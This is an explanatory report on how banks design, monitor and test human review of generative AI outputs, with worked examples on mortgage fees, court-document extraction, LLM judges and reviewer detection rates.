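# Human review of generative AI in banks: how it is designed, monitored and tested

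## What human review of generative AI means in a bank

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code in reply to a request. Banks use it mostly for language tasks, such as drafting letters and emails, summarising long documents and searching internal rulebooks. Some also use it for other tasks, and *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, mentions assessing credit risk and predicting failed trades. In most of these uses, an employee reads the output and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. This step is usually called human-in-the-loop review. In the trade-press overview *Generative AI in Financial Services*, Harmon (2026) counts it among the common features of generative AI systems in banks.

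Banks rely heavily on human review because generative AI makes mistakes that its developers cannot fully prevent. A bank that uses it needs a way to catch those mistakes before they reach customers, and often that check is one person reading the output on a screen.

### A letter about a mortgage fee

Suppose a customer with a five-year fixed-rate mortgage writes to his bank to ask what it would cost to repay the loan early. He owes £150,000. Under his contract, the early-repayment fee is 5% of the balance in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on down to 1% in the fifth. He is in the fourth year, so the fee is 2%, or £3,000.

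The bank's AI system drafts a reply that thanks the customer for his message, explains why lenders charge such a fee, and puts it at 1% of the balance, £1,500. An employee in the mortgage service team has the draft on her screen, with buttons to send or edit it.

If she sends the letter, the customer may sell his house or move to another lender, relying on the figure. The bank then either charges him £3,000 and faces a complaint backed by its own letter, or honours the letter and loses £1,500. Harmon lists fees among the subjects where inaccurate replies most undermine customers' confidence.

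The employee cannot detect the error from the letter alone. The arithmetic is right, since 1% of £150,000 is £1,500, and the percentage comes from the customer's own contract, but from the row for the wrong year. She can find the mistake only by opening the contract and checking how long the loan has run.

### Why the wrong figure reads as well as the right one

A large language model (LLM) produces the draft. An LLM is trained on text and generates text in reply to a prompt, which is the instruction plus any accompanying material, here the customer's message and perhaps the bank's fee table. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. To write a letter, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the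 letter is complete.

The model generates "Thank you for your message" and a fee of "1%" by the same procedure, with no separate step to confirm the fee unless the bank builds one. Many banks supply the model with approved internal documents with each request, as Harmon describes. This helps, but a model with the correct fee table in its prompt can still reproduce the wrong row.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by an LLM that is false or unsupported by its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. First, a model that cannot reliably separate true statements from false ones will, for statistical reasons, generate some false ones. Second, developers score their models on tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20%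 chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average. Admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and admitting ignorance would score better. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how existing tests are scored.

The smooth tone also comes from the tuning that developers usually do after the first training, which uses human ratings of the model's answers. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a plausible invented answer can therefore earn a higher reward in tuning than an admission of ignorance. A colleague who was unsure of the fee in the mortgage letter would probably have written "I think" or left a gap, but the model's draft gives the employee no such sign of doubt.

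How far developers can eliminate hallucination is in dispute. One of the three complementary explanations of hallucination in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) rests on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of it across all possible inputs. A bank cannot infer from this proof how often its mortgage letters will be wrong, and that rate might be very low. The same review cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether they are right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If they could do the same for letters, the system could flag doubtful figures for the reviewer. But the evidence may not apply to letters, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being correct. A bank that wants to show its reviewers a confidence score would have to test the score on its own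 letters first.

The same prompt can also give different answers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to "2%" and 20% to "1%" when it reaches the fee in a letter. The software normally picks at random according to these probabilities, so about one letter in five will state the wrong fee of 1%. A tester who ran the prompt ten times before launch would still have about a one in nine chance of seeing only correct letters (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Engineers can set the software to always choose the most likely token. This removes most of the variation, but where the most likely token is wrong, the software will repeat the error consistently.

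Other changes come from outside the bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that outside suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice. A reviewer who has seen the AI write fifty correct fee letters therefore has less reason to trust the fifty-first than if a colleague had written them.

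### In the loop and on the loop

The employee in the example is in the loop because the letter stays in the bank until she approves it. Under human-on-the-loop monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A chatbot, for example, would give the customer the figure directly while a member of staff followed a sample of conversations or waited for an alert. The customer would see the wrong fee first, and the bank would correct it afterwards only if someone noticed the error.

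The choice between the two depends largely on volume and on how serious a mistake would be. The FSB suggests that people approve every output where accuracy matters more than speed, and intervene only when necessary in work such as routine customer enquiries. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority says customer identity and fraud checks are already highly automated, though he wants banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". The FSB has since issued its final guidance. Most of the changes listed in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* concern AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision.

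Human involvement does not by itself ensure effective oversight, and the FSB lists the belief that it does among the misconceptions that weaken oversight. In its June report, the FSB calls oversight "meaningful" only when the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. In the mortgage team, ability means the reviewer can open the contract and knows how to read the fee table. Authority means she can hold the letter back without asking permission. She has less incentive to intervene if her manager judges her by letters per hour, because each contract she opens lowers her count.

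Even a reviewer with all three can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. After forty correct letters in a row, she might send the forty-first after a quick read because it looks just like the others. Fast drafting adds to the pressure on reviewers. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Drafts that used to take one to three working days now take about 45 seconds, but the underwriting team still has to review them. Review then becomes the slow part of the process, and managers who want more speed will try to shorten it next.

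### The review as a control

A control is anything a bank does, by hand or by machine, to prevent an error or find it in time, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment, reconciling two ledgers daily, or setting a spending limit in a computer system. Human review becomes a review control when the bank relies on it as a safeguard and gives it an owner, a procedure and records. For the mortgage letters, the owner might be the head of mortgage servicing. The procedure might require the reviewer to open the loan record, check the draft's balance, year and percentage against it, and pass unclear contracts to a specialist. The records would show who approved which letter, when, and with what changes.

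Written review procedures often lack detail. Speaking about company controls in general, an auditing specialist named Lister told Compliance Week that staff know what they do when they review something but may never have written it down. This matters more with AI drafts. If the written procedure is only "review the letter", one employee may check the fee and another the spelling, and both will click the same approval button.

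Large banks commonly divide responsibility for controls among three lines of defence. The first is the business, which runs the process and owns its risks. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set the rules and challenge the business on how well it follows them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

Suppose the mortgage reviewer stops opening contracts. Her team leader, in the business line, has the best chance of noticing early. He might see that she clears letters in twenty seconds, or that she has not edited one for a month. But he is also responsible for the length of the queue, and a fast reviewer keeps it short. The compliance department won't see the problem unless it compares a sample of approved letters with the contracts, or receives figures from somebody who does. In the United States it also has less guidance than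 it would for an ordinary credit model, because the April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out. Internal audit is the most independent but checks least often, so months of letters may have gone out before an auditor looks at them.

Each line can also rely too much on the other two. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, senior officials at the Bank of England and the FSB have recently argued that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risk and that firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. In the example, that person would have to consider the fee table and the reviewer's workload as well as the letter.

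### A good design and a working control

Auditors ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether it works in daily use. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of listed companies in the United States, states the difference most clearly. It was written for controls over financial reporting, not for AI, so a bank applies it to customer letters only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because in accounting it is common for a person to check figures before release.

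A control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect the errors in question when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if they do carry it out that way. If the mortgage reviewer has no access to contracts, the design is ineffective, however diligent she is. If she has access but has stopped using it, the design is effective but the control is not operating effectively. Customers receive the same wrong letter in both cases.

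The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. Applied to the mortgage letters, from weakest to strongest, they look like this:

| Test | What the tester does | What can escape the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the reviewer how she checks a fee | Any gap between her description and her practice |
| Observation | Sits beside her while she works | Her habits when nobody is there |
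| Inspection of records | Reads the log of approvals and changes | Careless approvals, which leave the same entry as careful ones |
| Re-performance | Works out each fee again from the contract | Errors outside the sample |

Under the standard, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control works. Brian Christensen of the consultancy Protiviti told Compliance Week that "it's not satisfactory to say someone is doing it." A tester who re-performs the check by starting from the same fluent AI-drafted letter may fall into the same automation bias as the first checker, so the tester has to start with the contract.

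The PCAOB also asks for more evidence as the risk attached to a control rises. Factors that raise this risk include reliance on an individual's performance, the difficulty of the judgements involved and changes in the volume of work. Review of AI drafts can easily involve all three. Under the standard, a control can still count as effective despite an occasional lapse. A single missed or caught fee therefore does not prove whether the mortgage review works.

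### Measurement and judgement

A bank can assess the operating effectiveness of the review control through formal monitoring, which means measuring it with tools and defined indicators, such as rates of error detection and escalation. In the survey behind WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only about one bank in five does this for generative AI. The alternative is judgement-based assessment, in which managers conclude that the control works based on experience, discussion or the absence of complaints.

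Auditors tend to give judgement too little credit. A team leader who has handled mortgages for fifteen years may know that the fee table changed last month, or that the newest reviewer is struggling with older contracts, long before any indicator changes. If the team sends only ten mortgage letters a week, she may be able to read them all. But she cannot see the errors that nobody reports. A customer who is quoted too low a figure for repaying a mortgage, and decides not to repay, will never learn that the figure was wrong. A customer who is quoted too high a figure may stay with the bank because of it, and will not complain either. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the letters are correct. Under a parallel PCAOB rule for accounts, the severity of a control weakness does not depend on whether a misstatement has actually occurred.

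Rates of changes and approvals can also mislead. A reviewer who moves a comma in every letter will have a high rate of changes but may never have caught a wrong fee. The FSB advises firms that use AI agents to look into cases where staff approve everything without modification. This is sensible, but a good reviewer would also approve everything if all the drafts were right. To tell a careless reviewer from a good one, the bank has to find out which drafts were wrong, which takes more than counting changes and approvals.

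Whether banks know if their reviewers catch errors is a separate question from whether the reviewers do catch them. A survey of banks' monitoring practices can help answer the first question but provides little evidence on the second. Answering the second requires cases where someone knew the right answer and could compare it with what the reviewer let through.

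## How banks set up the review step: evidence from their own accounts

Before employees can check AI drafts, their bank has to decide which drafts they will see, when, and with which documents beside them. It also has to decide who should review each draft, what reviewers may do with a draft they doubt, and what the system will record. Few banks have described these decisions publicly. Santander Brazil gave one of the fullest accounts when two of its staff presented its system for lawsuits at a conference run by Pega, which supplies the bank's workflow software. The transcript, Pega's *Transforming Legal Operations* (2025), is rough in places, but the speakers are candid about how the checking changed over time.

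### The choices in a review step

A bank can have staff read every output, a random sample, or only the outputs that a rule picks out. Morgan (2025), in *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop*, compares the rule-based approach with credit card lending, where software could decide every application but a person steps in at set thresholds for affordability or default risk. In American Banker's *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI-generated 'workslop'*, Zach Wasserman, chief financial officer of Huntington Bank, says a bank needs "lots of control" where it relies on the exact output. He contrasts this with tools that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer, who keeps the parts that seem right, though his reasoning holds only if the programmer checks the suggestions properly.

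Review can come before or after an output takes effect. At the Singapore bank OCBC, an LLM explains to analysts why an account looks like a money mule account, one that criminals use to pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the bank, describes a rating tool on the analysts' screen through which experts periodically give feedback on these explanations. This feedback can improve later prompts, but it comes too late for an analyst who has already relied on a wrong explanation.

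The employee who asked for the draft is the cheapest reviewer because she already knows the case, but she also wants to finish it, which gives her an interest in approving the draft quickly. A colleague has less of that interest but must first learn the case. A specialist costs more per hour than either.

The reviewer also needs something to check the draft against. In Santander's demonstration, the speakers showed where in a 50-page court document the model had found its answers. Such pointers save a lot of reading, but they direct the reviewer only to passages the model used, so she may miss a later page that changes the amount of the claim.

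A reviewer's power to reject a draft depends partly on how much work rejection creates for her. She has less freedom to object if approval takes one click and rejection means writing the letter from scratch. A financial services worker in a Stanford survey, quoted in American Banker, described having to choose between rewriting a colleague's AI-generated work, sending it back, and deciding to "just call it good enough".

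Finally, the bank has to choose what to record. If the system keeps only the final letter, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer corrected the fee or the model got it right. The bank needs to keep the original draft too, with the reason for any change. Santander's software also logs how often a case is sent back for rework.

### Santander Brazil: from full review to spot checks

Courts send Santander documents of up to nearly 200 pages, and a person needs about a minute to read each page. An LLM now reads them and fills in a set of fields, such as the judge's name, the value of the claim and whether Santander is a party to the case. In early use, it filled in made-up answers when the document didn't contain the information, so the team added an instruction to the prompt to leave the field blank in those cases.

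For the first three or four months, analysts corrected the fields on screen while an engineer adjusted the prompt. The bank had set a target of 95% accuracy because staff doing the same work reached about that level. Slides that Pega published with the talk show average accuracy at this stage rising from about 73% to 98.5%. The largest jump, from about 87% to 96.7%, came when the bank switched to a newer model, GPT-4. Analysts also reviewed a small share of live cases. The speakers said that once accuracy on these cases came out at 97% or 98%, nobody could dispute the data.

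The comparison with human staff is weaker than it sounds because both accuracy figures may leave out undetected mistakes. One speaker said the 95% figure for staff came from the software's count of cases sent back for rework. A wrong name that nobody noticed would not send a case back, so the staff's true accuracy may have been lower. The model's true accuracy may also have been lower if analysts missed some of its mistakes.

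By the time of the talk, a person checked the answers in only one of every 5,000 to 10,000 cases. The speakers gave the volume as a thousand cases a month at one point and "thousands" at another. At a thousand a month, checking one case in 5,000 means one check every five months. If 98.5% accuracy means that 1.5% of cases contain an error, about 75 of those 5,000 cases would contain one, and a single random check would have a 1.5% chance of finding one. The speakers described the spot check mainly as a way to notice when the courts change how they present information, but checks this infrequent would be slow to catch such a change.

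Santander also has two automatic safeguards. The software resubmits documents to the model at random and compares the answers, which can reveal a change in the model but not an answer that was wrong from the start. It also raises an alarm when accuracy drops below 97%. One speaker said the system updates this figure when a user changes something. People now enter the process only after the model has filled in the fields, so they have fewer chances to change them.

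The bank was also completing a step in which the model drafts the reply to the judge and a lawyer reads it before it goes out. If the model has misread the value of the claim, the reply may use the wrong value throughout and so look consistent. The lawyer would have to check the court document to find the error.

### Answers to customers

In a call centre, the employee sees a suggested answer on screen while the customer waits, often with a link to the internal document it came from. Alenka Grealish of the research firm Celent told American Banker that she rarely sees poor output in such uses, because the task is narrow, the bank can train its staff, and the model draws on approved documents.

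The errors that remain can be hard to catch. Suppose a customer calls to ask whether he can withdraw money from his savings account without a penalty. The model finds the current terms, which allow it, and drafts an accurate summary. But he opened his account three years ago under older terms, which charge 90 days' interest. An employee who follows the link to the source will see that the answer matches the document. To catch the mistake, she has to look up when he opened the account while he waits on the line.

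Some banks are testing AI answers that no person reviews. Kazimierz Kelles-Krauz, head of digital channels at HSBC's retail business in Hong Kong, says in HSBC (2025) that trials confirmed a chatbot could feasibly handle customers without passing them to staff.

### Summaries of adviser meetings

LLMs can also summarise recorded client meetings for the file. Banks have published little about how staff check these summaries. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) proposes a way to test tools that draft text or summarise documents and email threads. The test uses material from the bank's own field to expose subtle errors. The outputs of these tools can influence a bank's decisions even if they never enter its accounts directly.

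The most damaging errors in meeting summaries are likely to be omissions. Suppose a client tells his adviser that he could accept a 10% fall in his investments, but that he will need £40,000 in two years for his daughter's university fees. The summary records only that he "is comfortable with moderate losses". This is accurate, but a colleague who later reads the file can't tell that the fees were left out, and may move all the client's money into shares.

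The adviser is the natural reviewer because she was in the room. If she reads the summary within the hour, she will probably remember the £40,000. After five more meetings she may not, and replaying the whole recording would use up the time the tool saved. She also has a personal interest in the summary, because a record that the client understood the risks protects her if he complains. One remedy is a form with fixed fields for planned withdrawals and dates, so an omission leaves a visible gap.

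### Credit files and loan losses

In corporate lending, generative AI drafts part of an application that a credit officer or committee will decide. *GenAI Model Risk Management and Governance in Financial Services* (2026), the consultancy iason's summary of an Alan Turing Institute report, describes a tool that drafts sections of these applications from uploaded documents. A person stays in the loop, and a second model monitors the output daily.

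A typical error would be to take the parent company's operating profit instead of the whole group's, from the next column of the same table. An analyst who knows the borrower may find the number odd and check it, but she is less likely to notice that the draft omits a note on page 80 about a broken loan condition, because no number looks wrong.

American accounting rules require banks to estimate an allowance, the money they set aside for loans that customers may not repay. Accounting advisers interviewed in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) say that banks use AI to refresh credit scores, update the value of property that secures a loan, and match terms across loan documents, while people decide the size of the allowance. The advisers are referring to AI in general, not only language models. Gabe Nachand of Baker Tilly explains that auditors and supervisors must be able to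 trace how the bank arrived at the figure, which some AI tools do not allow.

A person who makes the final decision can still rely on an error from an earlier step. Suppose a business owes $800,000 on a loan secured by a warehouse worth $700,000, but the AI picks up the $900,000 value of a larger unit on the same estate. If the bank puts the chance of default at 5% and we ignore the cost of selling the building, its expected loss should be 5% of the $100,000 shortfall, or $5,000. With the wrong value, the bank calculates no shortfall and an expected loss of zero. A committee that reviews the total for thousands of loans will not notice a missing $5,000. If the same fault affects 400 similar loans, the allowance is $2 million too low, yet no single loan stands out. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the address on the valuation with the address in the loan contract.

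Nachand says he has not seen a bank correct its accounts because of bad data linked to an AI model that estimates loan losses. But he says banks do not typically let AI make that estimate, so there has been little opportunity for such a correction. He expects that supervisors would trust AI estimates only after banks had run them alongside their existing methods for a long time.

### Narratives for suspicious-activity reports

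A bank that suspects money laundering or fraud must file a report with the authorities. In the United States, it normally has to do so within 30 days of first detecting the activity. The report's narrative section covers who did what, when, where and how. The customer must not learn of the report, so they can't complain about a false statement in it.

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, gave raw case data to older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple cases, but in cases with several suspects and long payment histories they invented transactions and contacts, even when prompted to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts cancelled out the time saved in writing them.

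An invented payment looks like any other payment in the draft, but it is easy to disprove by checking the account records. Naik and colleagues therefore built a validation step that compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the original data and passes discrepancies to an investigator. Six investigators at a large fintech company then rated the results, giving average scores of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency gains. The team converts the efficiency score to 61% and presents it as the time saved, but the score is a rating and does not measure time. The ratings also do not show how many false statements the investigators caught.

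OCBC uses its explanations at an earlier stage, when an analyst decides whether an alert deserves a full investigation. A predictive model scores each customer, and a technique called SHAP divides the score into the contributions of individual facts, such as a sudden rise in incoming payments. The LLM then turns the ten largest contributions into prose. Zhang and colleagues tested three LLMs on 20 alerts. Two common errors were exaggerating contributions, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out. The LLM the bank chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

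An analyst probably won't notice a contribution given as 3.4 instead of 0.34, because the number has no everyday meaning, though she might notice a tenfold error in a bank balance. She could check the figure against the chart of contributions, but the bank added the prose because analysts using an earlier version of the system found these charts slow to interpret. All 20 test alerts also concerned confirmed mules, so the test didn't measure how persuasive the explanations are when the customer is innocent, which is where a wrong one would do most harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the text may influence analysts and that subtle misstatements still get through.

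Ordinary software around a model can cause errors too. The anti-money-laundering system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) used one template for two kinds of alert, one based on specific payments and the other on a general indicator. For the general kind, it wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" in text meant for an official report. An attentive reader would notice the zero, but if the template had said only "related payments", it would have been much harder to see that the text cited payments as evidence when there were none. The developers have since given each kind of alert its own wording.

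### Automated triage before the reviewer

If a bank's staff cannot read everything a language model writes, the bank can have a second model grade the output first, a method engineers call LLM-as-judge. Breeden (2025), who runs an analytics firm, describes a version for banks and insurers in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*. Staff first write a list of statements that must be true if a message complies with the rules. The judge compares each sampled message with each statement and rates how well they agree. The system archives the messages that pass and puts the doubtful ones on a dashboard for people to review.

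Breeden prefers a list of specific statements to a general question such as whether the message is ethical. Developers train both models on similar text, so the judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the message. Specific statements leave it less to interpret, but the result depends on which ones are listed. The faulty mortgage letter would pass the test "the letter states the early-repayment fee". It would fail "the percentage matches the current year of the customer's contract" if the judge had the contract and the loan's start date and read the table correctly. For figures like these, a conventional program that looks up the rate is safer than a second language model.

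*Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, a shorter article by Breeden (2025), claims that the judge filters "the vast majority of compliant messages". A bank can learn from this how much reading it can save, but not how many faulty messages the judge lets through. A judge that archived every message would also satisfy the claim.

To see what a miss costs, imagine 10,000 letters of which 200 are wrong. The judge flags 90% of the wrong letters and 5% of the correct ones:

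| | Wrong letters | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a reviewer | 180 | 490 |
| Archived unread | 20 | 9,310 |

The reviewers now read 670 letters instead of 10,000. If they catch 80% of the 180 wrong letters they see, they stop 144 and miss 36. Another 20 wrong letters never reach them, so the two steps together catch 72% of the errors. Better reviewers could raise this to 90% at most.

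The 20 archived letters are also recorded as having passed a check, and nobody learns from them. A bank can look for such letters by sampling the archive, but a random sample of 100 letters would miss all 20 about four times in five. The bank would need to read around 1,300 letters to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

OCBC accepts a similar loss in its predictive model, which passes on only cases that score above 0.8. In tests on cases its analysts had reviewed, about one in five real mule accounts scored below 0.8.

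Opinion is divided on whether one AI should check another. Morgan insists that expert review must come from a person, not another AI agent. Santander's speakers said the bank was considering a second model to validate the first. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), Hong Kong's banking supervisor, runs a sandbox in which banks try out generative AI under its supervision. According to HKMA (2025), the second group of participants will look further into "A.I. vs A.I." methods. A bank could reasonably do both, using an AI judge to rank the queue and a person to review every letter where a mistake would be serious, though this would save less reading than relying on the judge alone.

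### Capacity and cost

The number of people available often determines how much a bank reviews. OCBC's system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and its analysts can investigate about 100 of them. Zhang and colleagues say that a lower threshold would find more money mules but would produce more alerts than the team could handle.

In the most widely quoted cost estimate, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of an AI agent that performs a customer service task in a bank. It puts the fees for running the model at 20 to 25%. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10 to 20% of cases. It bases these estimates on its own analysis and does not explain how it calculated them.

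Variable costs rise with each additional case, so they exclude fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In McKinsey's example, an agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to $15,000 to $20,000. The extra 2,500 customers therefore cost about $5,000, or $2 each. If oversight makes up 70 to 75% of this variable cost, it costs $1.40 to $1.50 per customer, which is only about 23 to 38% of the total cost at the original volume.

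The same figures give a rough idea of how long a reviewer has for each case. If experts review 10 to 20% of cases, each review costs between $7 and $15, which pays for 7 to 15 minutes at an assumed $60 an hour. That would be plenty for checking one fee against a contract, but tight for reviewing a company account with several owners in different countries. The calculation combines McKinsey figures for slightly different tasks, so a bank should repeat it with its own numbers.

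Oversight can also account for a high share of the cost because the model is cheap. If model fees fell by half, a share of 75% would rise to about 86%, even if staff read the same number of letters.

Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB has since cited the estimate in arguing for less review. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, he warns that requiring approval too broadly can cancel the efficiency gained from automation. He would keep human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, and drop it for routine tasks like assembling documents. McKinsey similarly advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person.

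Both suggestions make sense if the bank knows which reviews catch errors. Otherwise, it will be tempted to cut the slowest reviews, which may be the careful ones. Too little checking also tends to create work for other people. In the Stanford survey, employees in a range of industries estimated spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of poor AI-generated work they received.

### What banks choose to publish

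Most of these accounts come from people with a reason to present the system well. Santander's staff spoke at a supplier's conference, and Morgan, who retells their story, works for that supplier. He reports 99% accuracy "in interpreting and responding to" long legal documents, and a 95% service level. The bank's speakers reported up to 98.7% accuracy in filling in fields and said that 99% of cases met their deadline. They were still finishing the step that drafts responses. Morgan offers the case as an example of keeping people in the loop, but doesn't mention that a person checks the extracted fields in only one of several thousand cases.

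Banks tend to describe how they test AI without giving the results. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told American Banker that the bank tests every AI model on 16 parameters, including error and hallucination. He did not say how the models scored or what happened when an employee checked their output.

Ten banks, including HSBC, Citibank and Standard Chartered, took part in the first round of Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox. The Hong Kong government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) lists financing approval and suspicious-transaction reports among the planned uses. The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* reports that the trials cut the time needed to prepare suspicious-transaction reports by 30 to 80%. About 86% of users rated the systems favourably, and users found over 70% of the AI-written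 credit assessments valuable for reference. These figures measure speed and satisfaction, so they would not fall if an investigator overlooked a false statement, and the time saved might even increase.

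## How a bank can measure whether reviewers catch errors

A bank's software can log what a reviewer did with each draft. Finding out which drafts contained errors is harder, because the bank relies on its reviewers to find them.

The European Union's data protection supervisor defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). For a mortgage letter, the outcome that matters is whether the fee is correct when it reaches the customer.

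### Four outcomes and four rates

Imagine two banks whose AI systems each write 10,000 drafts a month. In both, 200 drafts are wrong, and reviewers change or reject 300. Every draft falls into one of four groups:

| | Reviewer intervenes | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | Hits: 120 in bank A, 20 in bank B | Misses: 80 in bank A, 180 in bank B | 200 |
| Draft is correct | False alarms: 180 in bank A, 280 in bank B | Correct acceptances: 9,620 in bank A, 9,520 in bank B | 9,800 |
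| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

| Rate | Formula | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Hits ÷ all wrong drafts | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| False alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all correct drafts | 180 ÷ 9,800 = 1.8% | 280 ÷ 9,800 = 2.9% |
| Override rate | (Hits + false alarms) ÷ all drafts | 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% | 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% |
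| Residual error rate | Misses ÷ all accepted drafts | 80 ÷ 9,700 = 0.8% | 180 ÷ 9,700 = 1.9% |

Both banks have an override rate of 3%, so a manager who looks only at that rate cannot tell whether review works. Bank B's reviewers caught 20 errors, which is not much better than the six or so they would have caught by picking 300 drafts at random.

An easy first step is to check the drafts that reviewers changed. A colleague who compares all 300 with the contracts will find that 40% of the changes in bank A were needed, against 7% in bank B. The low figure is enough to cause concern about bank B, but this check doesn't give the detection rate. Suppose a third bank has a much worse model that gets 1,200 drafts wrong. If its reviewers also change 300 drafts and catch 120 errors, 40% of their changes are needed, as in bank A, but they catch only one error in ten.

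The residual error rate matters most to customers, but it depends on the model as well as the reviewers. Suppose bank B buys a better model that gets only 50 drafts wrong, and its reviewers still catch one in ten. Then 45 wrong letters go out, a residual error rate of about 0.5%. This is lower than bank A's rate, although bank B's reviewers are no better than before. A bank that wants to know what its reviewers contribute needs to measure the detection rate as well.

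The bank also has to define what counts as catching an error. If a reviewer corrects a comma in a letter but leaves the wrong fee, that counts as a miss, even though the software logs a change. It makes sense to count serious errors separately, because otherwise a reviewer who finds every misspelt name but no wrong fees could have a respectable detection rate.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

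A reviewer who rejects every draft has a detection rate of 100%, so a bank also needs to know the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound drafts the reviewer rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

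In this theory, each draft raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion is higher on average for wrong drafts than for correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer intervenes when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. In the basic version of the model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with automated aids, suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both groups of drafts, and d′ is measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong drafts from correct ones.

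The formula is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. For bank A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(1.84%) is −2.09, so d′ is 0.25 + 2.09, or about 2.3. For bank B, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(2.86%) is −1.90, so d′ is about 0.6.

A manager can use this difference to choose a remedy. If bank A's reviewers lowered their threshold until they caught 80% of errors, the model predicts that they would change about 650 correct drafts, up from 180. That is about 12 more needless changes for each extra error caught. At five minutes a change, the bank would spend an hour's work to stop a letter that might cost it £1,500, which is worthwhile. In bank B, catching even 60% of errors this way would mean changing about 3,500 correct drafts, so telling reviewers to be stricter is nearly useless. They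 need a better way to tell wrong drafts from correct ones, such as access to the contracts.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues for looking beyond overall performance. It gives the example of two forensic analysts who both trust their AI tools but make different errors because of how the tools affect their weighing of the evidence.

The model fits some review work badly. A mortgage reviewer who opens the contract is almost certain whether the fee is right, and one who doesn't open it has hardly any idea. If a team checks 60% of its letters against the contract and approves the rest unchecked, it will catch about 60% of the errors, like bank A. Asking this team to be more suspicious would only lead it to reword letters it hadn't checked. A manager should look at how often reviewers open the contract before drawing conclusions from d′.

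### Checking approved drafts again

By examining the drafts that reviewers changed, the bank can count hits (errors they caught) and false alarms (correct drafts they changed). It still needs to estimate how many errors remain in the drafts they approved. The most direct way is to draw a random sample of the approved drafts and have someone independent work out the right answers from the source documents.

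Errors are rare among approved drafts, so the sample has to be large. In bank A, 500 approved drafts contain about four errors on average. If the checker finds exactly four, the bank can be 95% confident only that all 9,700 approved drafts contain between about 20 and 200 errors, which means reviewers caught between 38% and 85% of errors. A sample of 2,000 with 16 errors would narrow that range to roughly 49% to 73%, but would take 200 hours to check at six minutes a draft.

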